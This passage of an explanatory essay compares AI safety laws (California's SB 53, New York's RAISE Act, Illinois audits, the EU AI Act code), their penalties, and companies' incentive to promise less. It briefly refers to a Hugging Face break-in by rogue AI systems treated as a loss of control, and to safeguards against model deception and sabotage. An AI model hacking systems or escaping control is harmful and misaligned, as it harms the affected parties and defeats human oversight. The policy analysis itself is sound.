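Under California's SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and doing so does not require showing that the promise affected anyone's purchase. SB 53 therefore avoids the materiality problem that a deception case would face. The law separately prohibits materially false statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

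But under SB 53, the company still writes the promise. It can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because the company can publish these after the change, SB 53 is weaker on this point than the minimum list, which would require advance notice.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by such models, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI answered that it needed these safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified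 the meaning in the model's safety report.

The second accusation followed the release of GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. This accusation would be easier to prove than the first, because outsiders can see whether a document has been published. Neither accusation has been established.

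SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. A company must report a loss of control to the state only if it causes death or injury, and the break-in caused neither. This gap came from an amendment that, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California was wrong to settle for a narrower law.

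New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

### Audits in Illinois

California and New York rely mainly on what developers publish about themselves. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

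Audits would make breaches easier to detect. An auditor with access to OpenAI's systems could have checked whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the disputed safeguards, which nobody outside the company could easily do. But if auditors check only whether a company followed its framework, an undemanding framework will pass, just as weak controls can under the Accord.

California considered a similar rule for SB 53. An earlier analysis by the California State Assembly describes an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The legislature dropped it before passing the bill. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further bills that created a state framework for independent AI auditing, according to the blog post AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*

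### The European code

Signing the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the law behind it, the AI Act, is binding. Since August 2025, the act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The code, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, describes in detail how to meet these requirements.

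A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses must show this another way and can expect more questions. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts of the code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the Act required.

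Meta had signed the White House and Seoul commitments and would sign the Accord a year later. The code was the only one of the four directly linked to legal penalties. It was also more detailed, so Meta may have objected to the substance, as Kaplan said. But the company was still subject to the Act after refusing to sign the code.

The American and European penalties differ greatly for a large company. The table shows the maximum for one violation as a share of annual revenue.

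| Law | Maximum penalty | Company with revenue of 1 billion dollars | Company with revenue of 20 billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 1 million dollars | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| RAISE Act (New York), repeat violation | 3 million dollars | 0.3% | 0.015% |
| AI Act (European Union) | 3% of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | 3% | 3% |

Suppose a new model will earn a company 10 million dollars a day, and the company's framework requires two more weeks of tests. Skipping the tests would earn it an extra 140 million dollars. A single penalty under SB 53 would not deter the company even if the state were certain to find out, although it might also lose customers if it were sued. A fine of 3 per cent on revenue of 20 billion dollars would be 600 million dollars, which would deter the company if it thought the chance of paying was above about 23 per cent.

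### Do pledges delay laws or prepare them?

Critics of voluntary pledges argue that they delay legislation, because politicians can claim the industry has already dealt with the problem. Defenders argue that pledges let companies try out safety practices that legislators can later make compulsory. The record since 2023 offers some support for both arguments.

| Practice | Where companies promised it | What became of it in law |
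|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Seoul | SB 53 and the RAISE Act require it |
| Publishing a report with each new model | White House, 2023 | SB 53 requires it |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | White House, 2023 | California's SB 942 requires hidden labels |
| Protecting model weights | White House, 2023 | SB 53 requires companies to describe how they do it; the AI Act requires protection |
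| Outside testing | White House, 2023, and Seoul | SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use it; the EU code calls for it in many cases |
| Holding back a model that is too dangerous | Seoul | SB 53 does not require it; signatories of the EU code agree to it |

The defenders are clearly right about safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published one each by May 2024, so California did not have to invent the idea. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said the bill would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed. These existing practices made the law easier to pass, but they also meant that SB 53 required little new from those companies. The law changed more for developers that had no framework, and it made abandoning a framework harder for the others.

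As the table shows, American states have made companies publish documents, but SB 53 leaves the boldest Seoul promise, to hold back a dangerous model, to the companies. Having companies try out a promise voluntarily does little to help legislators if the companies never agree on what it requires.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill, failed while voluntary pledges were in place. It would have required annual independent audits and set penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train a model, or 30 per cent for later violations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The legislature passed it in August 2024, three months after the Seoul announcement, and Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected to the bill's focus on the largest models and did not base the veto on companies' promises. He then set up a working group to study the subject and signed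 SB 53 a year later.

Lobbying explains more of the difference between the two bills than pledges do. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after pressure from the technology industry. But companies sometimes cited pledges in their lobbying. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The request is direct evidence that OpenAI hoped a voluntary commitment would spare it a legal duty.

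The evidence that voluntary pledges delay legislation is strongest in Washington. The Biden administration had called the 2023 commitments a bridge to government action, but Congress had still passed no general law on frontier model safety when companies signed the Accord more than three years later. By then OpenAI itself was calling for mandatory national rules. The Indian Express reported that the White House meeting produced no movement towards regulation and the companies signed a pledge instead.

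There might have been no federal law even without the Accord, because Trump had rejected new guardrails before the meeting. If so, the pledge delayed nothing and may at least have given the companies a few deadlines to meet. Pledges also did not stop the laws in California, New York, Illinois and Europe, which suggests that pledges alone do not satisfy legislators.

The Hugging Face break-in seems to have influenced some companies more than any earlier pledge. In August 2026, a year after lobbying against SB 53, OpenAI said the law should go further. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thought this might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. AI Central makes a similar complaint about audits and embedded evaluators, which large laboratories can afford more easily than small developers. These concerns are a reason to check who would bear the cost of a new rule, but they do not make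 the rule a bad one, particularly if it exempts small companies, as the heaviest duties in SB 53 do.

### The incentive to promise less

Punishing companies for breaking their own promises has the same side effect as mill A's deposit, because a company can avoid the penalty by promising less.

Suppose a developer plans to run ten safety tests on its next model. It can promise all ten, which would earn it goodwill worth $300,000, or only the four easiest, which would earn it $100,000. In the rush before a release, it has a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one of the ten, but only a 5 per cent chance of missing any of the four.

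| Promise | Goodwill | Expected penalty at 1 million dollars | Gain without a legal penalty | Gain with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tests | 300,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 | −100,000 |
| Four tests | 100,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |

A legal penalty for breaking a promise can make the promise more credible but less demanding. For example, a company might promise ten tests if there is no penalty, but only four if there is one. It may still run all ten, but if the next release is running late, it can skip six of them without breaking its promise.

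Companies can do this without lowering any threshold. They can write "may" where they would once have written "will", or separate the promises that the state can enforce from those it probably can't. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the law and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Two months later, it withdrew the policy's pledge to pause. Anthropic gave other reasons for the withdrawal, and there is no evidence that SB 53 caused it. But a company with two documents can keep its more ambitious goals in the one that carries less legal risk.

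OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project shows another problem with vague wording. If a court accepts that a company's framework is ambiguous, the company may escape a penalty, and its competitors will learn to write ambiguous frameworks too.

Legislators can address this with a statutory minimum, a standard that applies whatever a company promises. If the law requires eight tests, the company in the example gains nothing by promising four. SB 53 sets a weak minimum. It lists the subjects a framework must cover but mostly lets the company decide how much to do about each. For instance, a developer must explain how it uses outside testers, but can write that it uses them when it considers them appropriate. The AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whether or not they have signed the code.

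With a legal minimum, the company will run the eight tests that the law requires, but it still has reason not to promise the other two. Legislators could reserve the heaviest penalties for breaches of the minimum and let companies change any promise above it after giving public notice. Deception law would still apply to a company that claimed to run ten tests and ran eight.
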